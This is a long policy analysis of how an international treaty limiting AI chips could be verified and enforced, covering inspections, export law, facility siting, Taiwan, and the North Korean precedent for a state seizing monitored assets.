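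### What cloud operators already see

Some of this monitoring would give inspectors only information that cloud companies already have. Ansari notes that providers' existing systems for billing, service and fraud detection cover the main indicators a regulator would want. A provider can count the chip-hours a customer uses, and warn when the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

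Companies that offer AI models as a service see more. Many already run classifiers on their customers' prompts to detect prohibited uses, according to Scher, so the hospital's provider may already be screening its notes. Inspections would change who receives the findings. The hospital can choose its provider and sign a contract with it, but it could not choose the inspectors, who might work for a rival government.

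Confidential computing protects customers more by running their jobs in a trusted execution environment that the cloud operator cannot see into. The operator would still know which customer rented which chips, for how long, and roughly how much data went in and out. The protection is also imperfect. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

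Confidential computing could also complicate the gateway. If traffic stayed encrypted inside the facility, the gateway would hash the encrypted version, and someone would have to supply the key when inspectors challenged it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the operator stores the keys. If the hospital alone held them, it would have to answer the challenge itself. That would be more private but inconvenient for a small customer.

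The same technology could help inspectors. Two parties can agree on a test program, give it their encrypted data, and receive only the result. The UK AI Security Institute piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy organization, to run confidential safety tests on AI models. The pilot shows that the basic procedure works between willing partners, but an inspection between rivals would be much harder.

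### Watching the gate or going inside

Arms control offers one model for protecting secrets during inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could station inspectors outside certain former missile factories for up to 13 years. The inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could not enter the trucks or the sites.

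Watching the factory gate worked for missiles because they are large and have to leave the factory to be useful. A trained model is a file, and its owner can use it without taking it out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is a similar checkpoint for data, but it would reveal little about work that stays inside. Scher and colleagues conclude that perimeter monitoring of a data center can give only some clues, and that inspectors would also need other methods.

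Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, although no member has ever made such a request. To protect unrelated secrets, the convention provides for "managed access", which allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit the analysis of samples to the relevant chemicals. The host must then make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in some other way.

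A secured cluster that returns only "pass" or "fail" limits what inspectors learn, much as chemical inspections can limit what a sample reveals. The comparison is imperfect because a chemist can test a sample for a known nerve agent, whereas forbidden training can use much the same equipment and software as permitted training. Covering up a server would also hide what the inspectors had come to check.

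Governments would also worry about the inspectors' equipment, since a sensor could contain a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs, take apart randomly chosen devices, and keep the equipment off the internet. They also suggest that staff from the inspected side accompany inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

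These safeguards look fairly convincing for a power meter, but much less so for a cluster that handles complete models. A meter can be simple enough for both sides to understand fully, and one that takes readings infrequently collects little worth stealing. A secured cluster would hold the weights of valuable models from many companies, and one theft could do more damage than years of leaked power readings. Inspectors could reduce the risk by testing one job at a time and erasing the data afterward.

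Under Article VII, military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security rules for visits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might find the different treatment unfair. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would probably use one of these sites, because it could restrict visitors there.

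If the Technical Body decides that it cannot verify what chips are doing, Article VII requires the operator to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off. This is the easiest check, and it reveals nobody's data, but customers such as the hospital and the drug company can no longer use those chips. Scher and colleagues expect that, until better technology exists, chips would probably have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. A strict Technical Body could therefore shut down a large part of a country's computing at the start, and much of the harm would fall on customers because the verification technology is unfinished.

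## Where should declared facilities stand, and whose law governs them?

The MIRI draft leaves the choice of sites mostly to governments, as long as inspectors can reach the sites and there are few enough to monitor. The choice matters because the country where a building stands controls its electricity supply and physical access to it, no matter who owns the chips inside.

### Practical tests for a site

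The draft's suggested limit of 12 hours' travel from an international airport would probably exclude only very remote places. But in 12 hours, 100,000 H100s could do 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the amount at which the draft bans training. Even inspectors already at the airport with valid visas could arrive before a forbidden run finished only if the site had fewer than about 23,000 H100s. The largest sites would therefore need resident inspectors, and travel time would matter mainly for the smaller ones.

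The number of sites looks manageable if most of them are large. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026, by a rough estimate, will be 54 million H100-equivalents, which would fill 540 sites of 100,000 each. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. At 10,000 per site, the same stock would need 5,400 sites, nearly eight times as many as the IAEA monitors.

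Power limits where the large halls can go. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. A site that draws all its power from the public grid is easier to check, because inspectors can compare the supply with what the declared chips should use. That comparison is difficult if the building mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other computers. A site with its own power station would also need a meter on the generator. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could perhaps power a large hall without a grid connection.

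They recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities. Inspectors counting chips there might see other secrets, so the host would have a good reason to restrict their visits.

MIRI has published two contradictory versions of a note on this question. In the paper, Scher and colleagues write that alternative agreements "might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities". The version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, reads that alternative treaties "might prefer to proscribe treating AI datacenters as military facilities". Both give the same reason, that data centers could pose grave security threats. That reason fits the paper's wording better, since a dangerous building seems to need military protection, but the website's wording agrees with Scher and Thiergart's advice. Neither version makes its suggestion a rule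 of the draft itself.

Soldiers could guard the perimeter of a declared facility built outside any military base. A government could then protect the chips without exposing a missile unit or an intelligence office to foreign inspectors.

The draft does not require sites to be far from cities, although it treats large clusters as dangerous. It argues that a government could probably shut down a data center without much harm to its surroundings, and that many data centers already stand near cities. This argument is reasonable if shutting down means switching off the power, but less convincing if other countries might have to disable the chips by force, which would put people nearby at risk.

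### Several laws in one building

Even a well-chosen site is subject to more than one country's law. Suppose an American company runs a hall in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s, and a Chinese company wants to rent 2,000 of them. At least five sets of rules could apply:

| Source of law | What it controls | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | The building, its staff and its power | Malaysian police can enter the hall, and Malaysian officials can stop chips from leaving the country |
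| Chip designer's country | Who may receive or use the chips, even abroad | The United States can require a license |
| Operator's home country | What the company does anywhere | American courts can order the company to hand over data on its foreign servers |
| Customer's home country | What data the customer may send abroad | China requires a security assessment before some kinds of data leave the country |
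| Treaty | What governments must permit or forbid | Inspectors can check the chips and stop a banned training run |

The host country's law has the most direct force, because its police are nearby. American export law reaches further, and can cover a chip that never enters the United States. One provision, which BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* restated in January 2025, applies to a foreign-made item if both the product and its destination fall within set categories, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American license to enter Malaysia. The US government never enforced the Diffusion Rule and has now repealed most of it, but it has kept this provision's worldwide reach.

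The operator's home law can also restrict which customers share a hall. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits or restricts transactions that would give certain countries, including China, bulk access to Americans' sensitive data. If the Malaysian hall also held American medical records, the operator would have to prevent the Chinese customer from accessing them.

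### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. The US government filed a rule to restrict this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

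Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies to data centers "wherever located". BIS will decide applications case by case.

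The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824, and:

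12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s

The rule requires a license for advanced chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. In the Malaysian case, the operator is exempt because it is American, provided somebody files the necessary reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exempt companies must file them monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster assigns the reporting to whoever exports or transfers the chips.

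The exemption does not cover the Chinese customer. Renting it 2,000 H100s would provide about 31.6 million TPP, well over the threshold, so the deal would need a license. This holds even if the chips arrived years ago for another purpose, because the rule also covers a later change of use. The operator could not avoid the license requirement by signing with the customer's Singapore subsidiary, because the rule goes by the parent company's location.

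If the customer wanted only 700 H100s, the total would be about 11.1 million TPP, just below the threshold. But the rule counts linked data centers together, so another 700 chips in a second hall that shared work with the first would bring the total to 22.2 million. The threshold also seems to apply to all such customers combined, so two unrelated Chinese companies with 700 chips each would probably exceed it too.

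An operator that was already serving the Chinese customer when the rule came out has 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license, or it may "face future export restrictions". As recently as May, BIS (2026) guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop their existing activities.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, are exempt. The operator may therefore have to know both who the customer is and what it is computing, which again raises the privacy problems of the previous section.

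Malaysia has no vote on any of this, but it can refuse planning permission or electricity, and since 2025 it has required a permit to ship advanced American AI chips out of the country. If it tolerates evasion of the US rule, BIS may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

Nscale, a London company, rents Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland to the Singapore unit of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, relays a Bloomberg report that Nscale now needs American permission to continue. ByteDance once provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue. The United States can stop the arrangement even though Nscale, the chips and ByteDance's Singapore unit are outside both the United States and China.

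### Where a treaty would collide with export law

The US remote-access rule limits which companies can use a large number of chips, while the MIRI draft limits what anyone can train on them. A Chinese customer with 750 H100s would need no license under the US rule but could break the draft's training ban in a little over 15 days. Conversely, the treaty body might approve a harmless training run that the US government then blocks because of the customer's nationality.

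Inspection could cause a more awkward conflict with American export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Under Article IV of the draft, inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility and approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP. They could not take away data or storage devices, but without an exception, the operator might still need a license to let the Chinese inspector look at the equipment. Malaysia would also have to admit both inspectors, even when its relations with one of their governments were poor.

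A treaty would therefore need clauses that put its inspections ahead of national export and data laws. It would probably also have to limit how quickly a member could change the rules for chips in other countries. The November rule took effect 60 days before the public comment deadline. That is normal for an interim final rule, but it would alarm a country that had given up its own chips and relied on rented ones.

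### Four places to put the chips

Leaving chips in their owners' own countries is the simplest arrangement, and the MIRI draft assumes it. Few chips would have to cross a border, and each government could use its existing police and courts to enforce the rule. But a government planning to break the agreement would already have its whole stock within reach. In China, even the stock of American chips would not be negligible, because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of Nvidia H200 sales there in January 2026.

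Placing chips with an ally can make sense if the ally has spare electricity. The United States has already sought legal promises from host governments. Under a program for pre-approved foreign data centers announced in October 2024, the host had to assure the US that the technology would be "safe and secure", Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Such a promise would do little to reassure a rival, which would probably count chips in an allied country as American chips. Inspectors would also need one more government's consent. Scher and Thiergart argue that verification gets easier as fewer countries have large amounts of computing power, because fewer have to agree to it. They say the chips' location matters for this purpose, not who owns or uses them.

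A neutral host would be more acceptable to both sides, but no small country could power most of the world's chips. At Scher and Thiergart's power figure for the H100, 54 million H100-equivalents would draw about 70 gigawatts, while Switzerland uses about 6.5 gigawatts on average. More efficient chips would reduce the demand, but not nearly enough. A neutral country could still host a facility for special purposes, since one with 100,000 H100s would add 2 percent to Swiss consumption. Scher and Thiergart suggest building the trusted data center for rerunning sampled jobs in a neutral country. They expect the hardware to be the harder problem, because both sides would have to believe that nobody had hidden a weakness in the chips. If the chips came from Nvidia, American export law would apply to them unless the treaty provided otherwise.

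The fourth option is for rivals to place chips in each other's territory. If the United States and China each had 100,000 identical chips and exchanged all of them, each government could still seize 100,000 chips on its own soil. The exchange might still help if each owner kept staff at the foreign site and could disable its chips remotely, because the host could no longer count on using the chips it seized. But the United States actually has much more computing power than China, so a full exchange would give China the larger stock. Exchanging a small, equal number of chips would be fairer and could test whether the two sides can work inside each other's facilities. They could learn much the same by exchanging inspectors, with less at risk.

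The owner's territory looks like the least bad location for most chips. A neutral site is worth the trouble for a small facility that both sides must trust, particularly one that handles their most valuable models.

### How much can legal immunity protect?

Governments have some experience protecting foreign property from the country where it stands. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important state databases in a Luxembourg data center. People call this a data embassy, although it is not a diplomatic mission. Luxembourg promised to keep its officials out of the rooms unless Estonia consented, and that nobody could search or seize the equipment.

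International organizations have similar agreements. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has them with Switzerland and France, whose border crosses its site. Austria cannot send officials into the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna without the agency's permission. Austria also agreed to treat the agency's needs as equal in importance to those of essential government departments if public services such as electricity failed. A host agreement for a data center should copy that clause, because a government could shut the data center down by cutting its power, without entering the building.

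These promises have held partly because the hosts have had little to gain by breaking them. Luxembourg has no obvious use for Estonia's land register, and a particle accelerator has little military value. Estonia also doesn't rely only on Luxembourg's goodwill. It can encrypt its data so that a thief couldn't read it, and it keeps the originals at home, so it would lose only a copy. Chips are different because their value is in the computing they can do. A host that took them could wipe the owner's data and run its own jobs.

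Embassies have stronger legal protection than any data center, and governments have occasionally violated it. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice president. Mexico cut off diplomatic relations and took Ecuador to the International Court of Justice, but he was already in custody. Similarly, if a host government seized a hall of AI chips and completed a forbidden training run in three hours, a legal victory months later would be of little use.

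Immunity is still worth having against ordinary pressure from a host, which could otherwise use a tax dispute, a court order or a safety inspection to get into the hall. Each step might look legitimate. With immunity, any uninvited entry would be a clear breach that other members could respond to at once. Whether they could respond in time depends on what happens after a host expels the inspectors and keeps the chips.

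Too much immunity would also defeat the purpose of a declared facility, because an owner who could refuse entry to everyone could run forbidden jobs there. The immunity would therefore have to keep out the host country's officials but not the treaty's inspectors. Embassies are a poor model because they can refuse entry to both.

### Taiwan

Any agreement on AI chips has to include Taiwan in some way, because it makes most of them. But China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most countries do not recognize it as a state, so it probably could not sign as an ordinary member.

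Scher and colleagues suggest modeling Taiwan's role in an AI chip agreement on its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they write, but has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could likewise declare that it would follow the chip agreement and accept both routine and short-notice inspections.

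The government in Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, when many countries still recognized it as the government of China. The IAEA recognized Beijing instead in December 1971. Inspections in Taiwan continued because all sides found a legal arrangement that did not settle Taiwan's status, which is probably the most useful part of the precedent.

Taiwan's case also shows that such an arrangement depends heavily on a powerful guarantor. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. Washington then pressed Taiwan to close its largest research reactor and end work that could have led to a bomb. Inspections alone had not settled the matter, and Taiwan complied largely because it relied on American protection.

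The comparison is weakest on who would inspect. The nuclear agreement gives China no special role, but under the MIRI draft China would have a veto in the Executive Council and its own inspectors at sites that train larger models. Taiwan would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into its data centers, and even more reluctant to let them into its chip factories, which are among its most valuable assets. Taiwan might accept inspectors from third countries employed by the Coalition Technical Body, but China would then have to accept their reports about a place it considers its own. The draft does not say how to resolve this.

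### Countries that would host no chips

Most countries have few AI chips, and some might have no declared facility. If a country's only covered cluster were 40 H100s at one university, it would have to open a facility for them or send them abroad. If it sent them abroad, both governments would have to coordinate the route and the handover with the Technical Body.

Such countries would still have duties, such as watching for large chip purchases. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return, and say sanctions could be used if incentives fail. Scher and Thiergart add that many people can still use chips kept in a few places, as cloud computing shows.

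That is true as long as the host, the operator and the chip designer's government all allow the access to continue. The November rule gave operators 90 days to get permission to keep serving existing Chinese customers. A country without chips of its own could face the same deadline after a dispute unrelated to AI, and by then its hospitals and tax office might depend on the service.

A treaty could reduce the risk by guaranteeing each member a certain amount of computing, spread over facilities in at least two host countries, and requiring long notice before anyone could withdraw it. Members could also keep up to 16 H100-equivalents in an undeclared site, enough to run many existing models on a modest scale. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart suggest that, as one early action, the United States could refuse most chip exports to countries that are not close allies. They concede that this might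 reduce US influence over AI development in those countries and speed up China's chip industry. A country refused chips would also have less reason to trust the same government's promise of remote access.

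## What if a country expels the inspectors and keeps the chips?

In December 2002, North Korea expelled the IAEA inspectors who had been monitoring about 8,000 of its spent fuel rods. It kept the rods, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. This is probably the closest precedent for a host state that seizes a declared data center, although a host could put the data center to use much faster.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

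North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA did not enter into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analyzed the residue. Americium slowly builds up in separated plutonium, so the ratio of the two shows when the separation took place. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) recounts that the samples indicated three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that these produced 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one or two bombs.

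The inspectors asked to visit two waste sites that might have settled the question. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found it in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea had already announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. The United States considered bombing the reactor site, but in October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors.

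American contractors packed the rods into 400 steel canisters, which the IAEA sealed, and two or three inspectors stayed at the site. The rods contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons. Moon (2003) writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* that without the freeze, North Korea could have produced 500 to 700 kg by the end of 2001.

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras on December 22. Five days later it ordered the inspectors out. In January 2003 it declared that its suspended withdrawal from the treaty took effect immediately, although the treaty requires three months' notice.

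In October 2003 North Korea's official news agency, KCNA (2003), reported that the country had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June. Outsiders were unsure whether to believe it. The US secretary of state said there was no evidence for the claim, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003). The American nuclear scientist Hecker (2004) reported in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* that the storage pool was empty, but he could not tell whether the reprocessing plant had run. In 2005 South Korea's defense minister still thought North Korea had reprocessed only some of the rods, according to Arms Control Today's *North Korea Increasing Weapons Capabilities*. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

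### What inspection detected and what it could not prevent

Peh and Park argue that the North Korean case was not a failure of inspection. The inspectors found the undeclared plutonium despite North Korea's efforts to hide it. Their findings gave the Security Council a legal basis for demanding compliance and helped the United States negotiate the freeze. But the inspectors missed the enrichment program, partly because the Agreed Framework confined them to the frozen sites. They also could not stop North Korea from expelling them, since the IAEA can only report a breach and leave enforcement to others.

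Enforcement was slow. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council again on February 12, 2003, 47 days after the expulsion order. Moon reports that the council held no substantive discussion afterward because China and Russia opposed its active involvement.

Besides what inspectors find, a treaty's members need to know whether a discovery would leave them time to act. It did in North Korea's case, where they had eight years while the freeze held and then some months while the plant was running. For chips, the time could be much shorter.

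### How quickly could a host use a seized data center?

Suppose a government seizes a hall with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which together do 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second. As calculated earlier, they would reach the MIRI draft's ban of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, would take much longer:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

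Both times are based on every chip working on one job, using 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed. The host would also need about 130 megawatts of uninterrupted power, fast links between the chips, engineers who can manage a large training run, and working software and training data.

Some of these might be missing. A foreign operator's engineers could leave, or erase the software on their way out. The table shows how much difference poor conditions would make:

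| Conditions in the seized hall | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, 8-bit numbers, half of peak speed | under 3 hours | 58 days |
| The same with 16-bit numbers | under 6 hours | 116 days |
| All chips, 8-bit numbers, a tenth of peak speed | 14 hours | 289 days |
| Half the chips, 16-bit numbers, a tenth of peak speed | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |

Even a badly run hall would pass the draft's limit within three days, while the larger run could take years. These times don't include getting the hall working. If that took the host three weeks, the smaller run would take three weeks instead of three hours, but the larger one would take 79 days instead of 58. A government that planned the seizure could prepare the data and test its software beforehand on a cluster too small to declare.

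North Korea's steps took much longer:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Emptying the sealed canisters | 1 to 6 months (estimate) |
| Reprocessing the rods | about 5½ months (North Korea's account) |
| From cutting the seals to the first nuclear test | nearly 4 years |

The first estimate comes from *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003). Alvarez (2003), a former US official who had helped secure the rods, expected that separating enough plutonium for several weapons would take several months to a year or more. The date of the test does not show when North Korea could first have built a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the CIA thought North Korea might already have had one or two before it expelled the inspectors.

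If a case about the seized hall took 47 days to reach the Security Council, the chips could have done about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then, four-fifths of the larger run. The MIRI draft gives an accused government only five days to explain itself, but in that time the chips could still do 43 times the banned amount of computation.

However, a state that passed the draft's training limit after three hours of computing would have broken the agreement but might have nothing more dangerous than what was already public. The limit is deliberately cautious. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download in January 2025, took four times as much training as the draft allows. The 58-day figure is therefore the better comparison with North Korea's months of reprocessing, though it too is only a guess at where the danger starts.

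### How chips differ from fuel rods

A country that expels the inspectors could use the chips in a working data center immediately. With nuclear fuel rods, it would first have to extract the plutonium and build a bomb. The data center might also contain trained models, which the country could use for AI research without training new ones. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but models have improved considerably since then.

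Inspectors expelled from a data center would report the seizure within minutes, whereas discovering that North Korea's plutonium figures were wrong in 1992 took laboratory work. After the expulsion, outsiders would know little. Satellites might show that the data center was still giving off heat, but not what the chips were computing.

Inspectors would also struggle to find out afterward how the host had used the chips. Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste that inspectors can analyze years later, but a training run leaves only files, which the host can copy elsewhere and delete. Wolfsthal warned that even if North Korea's canisters were intact, inspectors could never be completely sure that the original rods were still inside, because North Korea had not let them take a detailed radiation profile of each one. Inspectors returning to a data center could identify every chip by its cryptographic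 key and still not know whether the host had trained a forbidden model in their absence.

Unlike plutonium, chips also go out of date, so a long standoff would help other countries more than it would in a nuclear case. This advantage would be smaller under the MIRI draft, which bans research into better AI chips, because the seized chips would lose less of their relative value if nobody else's chips improved.

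### Slowing the host down in advance

One remedy is to put fewer chips in each hall. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a single hall would need about 19 months for the larger run. But a government can send soldiers to ten halls as easily as to one, so smaller halls help only if they are in different countries. The total that a country could safely hold depends on how quickly others would respond:

number of H100s = FLOP limit ÷ (10¹⁵ × response time in seconds)

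If other countries needed 30 days to stop the host, it could have at most about 193,000 H100s without being able to finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within that time. To keep it below 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would have to be 386 H100s.

Such a cap could restrain a small host, but it is not realistic for China or the United States, the two countries that matter most. China's share of the world's stock, about 10 percent, would be roughly 5.4 million H100-equivalents, which could in principle do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 hours. In practice, chips spread across a country could not all work efficiently on one job, but even a tenth of them would need only 11 days. The United States has far more chips than China.

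Another remedy is to keep some chips turned off, which the MIRI draft requires whenever inspectors cannot verify what the chips are being used for. On its own, this would gain little time, because the host could turn them back on. North Korea's canisters caused a longer delay because each weighed several hundred pounds and had about 20 bolts. To get a comparable delay, the treaty partners would probably have to remove something the chips need, such as the network switches, and store it in another country, which would leave the chips unusable by anyone in the meantime.

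Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their plan leaves breakout times too short because it lets chips exist at all. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough. The North Korean case gives some reason to doubt that the political will would be there, since the other powers knew about the breach and could not agree on a response.

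The draft would also let its Executive Council limit annual production of AI chips, allowing for replacements and modest growth. That would stop a country from stockpiling before it withdrew, but it would not affect chips already installed. The council would have to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country with its own factories could keep adding chips after it left.

Withholding spare parts would also work slowly. In the small study of an American supercomputing center mentioned earlier, staff replaced 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, a hall of 100,000 chips would lose about 70 in 58 days. Even at 20 times that rate, it would lose fewer than 1,500, and the host could repair some servers with parts from broken ones. Losing suppliers would matter more over several years, especially for cooling and network equipment, but by then the host could have finished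 its run.

### Switching the chips off from abroad

Unlike plutonium, chips could be built so that they can be disabled remotely. Article VII of the MIRI draft mentions devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest two further options, which the draft does not require. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Or every new chip could need regular approval from several governments to keep running.

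A kill switch has to receive a command, so during a seizure the host could try to block it by cutting the hall's outside connections. That wouldn't help with chips that need a license, because they stop working when the license expires without being renewed. But the host could use them until then. If licenses lasted 30 days, a host that seized 100,000 chips just after a renewal could still do 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half of the larger run. Keeping the host below even 10²⁴ FLOP would require licenses that last less than three hours.

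Whoever holds the kill switch has great power over the host country. A government could threaten to shut down another country's hospitals and banks in a trade dispute, or disable its computing just before a war. A thief who stole the codes could do the same. Mutual kill switches might discourage such threats because each side could retaliate, but in a crisis each would also have a reason to act first. Since the shutdown would be permanent, a false alarm could destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware. An expired license does less damage because the chips can start again once somebody renews it.

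Requiring several governments to approve a license is meant to prevent any one of them from abusing the switch, but whether it does depends on how many must sign. Suppose five governments can sign licenses. If all five have to sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If one signature is enough, a host that is among the five can renew its own license after seizing the hall. If three have to sign, the host needs two other governments to keep the chips running, and the chips stop only if at least three governments refuse.

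Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each initially veto an Executive Council order to disable their own chips. The council could act against a smaller country if both agreed, which that country might well regard as unfair.

For now this is mostly hypothetical, because off-switches that could withstand a state are probably years away.

### Sanctions and attack

Under the MIRI draft, a government that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government that had already decided to seize the chips would be very unlikely to wait a year and then give them up. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers are difficult to enforce in practice, and cite North Korea.

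Economic pressure did not stop North Korea, and may have hastened the breakout. North Korea said it ended its nuclear freeze because oil deliveries had been halted. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, but the UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) found that they had "clearly not stopped" the nuclear program. Sanctions would probably be too slow to interrupt a two-month training run. They could still deter a country that trades heavily and buys its chips abroad, if other governments agreed on the penalties beforehand.

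Article XII of the draft would allow any member to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, given credible evidence that someone was trying to develop superintelligence. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, and keep harm to civilians as low as practicable. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

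A data center is an easier target than a buried enrichment plant. An attacker might be able to shut it down by cutting its power lines, unless it had its own generators, and the attack would not release radioactive material. But a government also has to consider what would follow a strike. In 1994 the United States drew back from striking North Korea because of the likely military and economic consequences, and Alvarez cites American estimates that a later war could cause more than a million South Korean casualties. An attack on a data center in China or the United States would risk nuclear war. A government is also unlikely to decide on an air strike within three hours, though it might within 58 days.

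### Easier to disable or easier to take?

Scher and colleagues cite short breakout times as a reason to consolidate chips. Outsiders can watch and disable a few known sites more easily than thousands of scattered ones, and a government that expects to lose its chips has less reason to seize them. In their notes, they also suggest putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

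The opposing argument is that the host can seize the same few sites more easily than thousands of small clusters. After collecting scattered chips, a host would still have to find a building with enough power and wire them together, which would probably take months.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. In the first hours the host has the advantage, because it can act before anyone abroad has decided what to do. Over the following weeks consolidation helps the outsiders, who know exactly how many chips there are and where. They have a reasonable chance of stopping a small or medium-sized host if a dangerous model takes months to train and they have agreed in advance how to respond. That chance becomes very small if training takes only a few hours or days.

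Consolidation would increase the danger less than opponents suggest. The MIRI draft would leave the largest data centers where they are, and a government that wanted 100,000 chips could seize one of them today, with no inspectors there to raise the alarm. The rule would mainly add chips from small clusters to the stock a government could seize.

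## Could several countries hold the chips jointly?

A government might hesitate to seize a data center if the chips in it belonged partly to its allies and trading partners. Supporters of shared custody would also prevent any country from using, moving or disabling the chips on its own. Nobody has tried this with AI chips, but governments have tried or proposed several versions for enriched uranium, which can fuel reactors or, if enriched further, bombs.

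### The 1946 plan for international ownership

The first and most ambitious proposal for joint ownership concerned nuclear technology. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was written by a US State Department committee. It proposed an international authority that would own and run every dangerous nuclear activity, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries and companies could still run safer reactors under license.

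The committee believed that inspection alone could not provide adequate security. It argued that a banned operation is far easier to discover than a violation at a permitted one. It also thought that an agency that only policed others would attract weaker staff and fall behind the technology. The second argument could apply to AI too, since inspectors who have never managed a large training run may not recognize a disguised one.

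The plan relied on the committee's belief that the authority could "denature" uranium and plutonium, making them very hard to use in bombs but still good for reactors, and then release them for national use. AI chips have no close equivalent, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer a hospital's query. Slow links between chips are perhaps the nearest thing.

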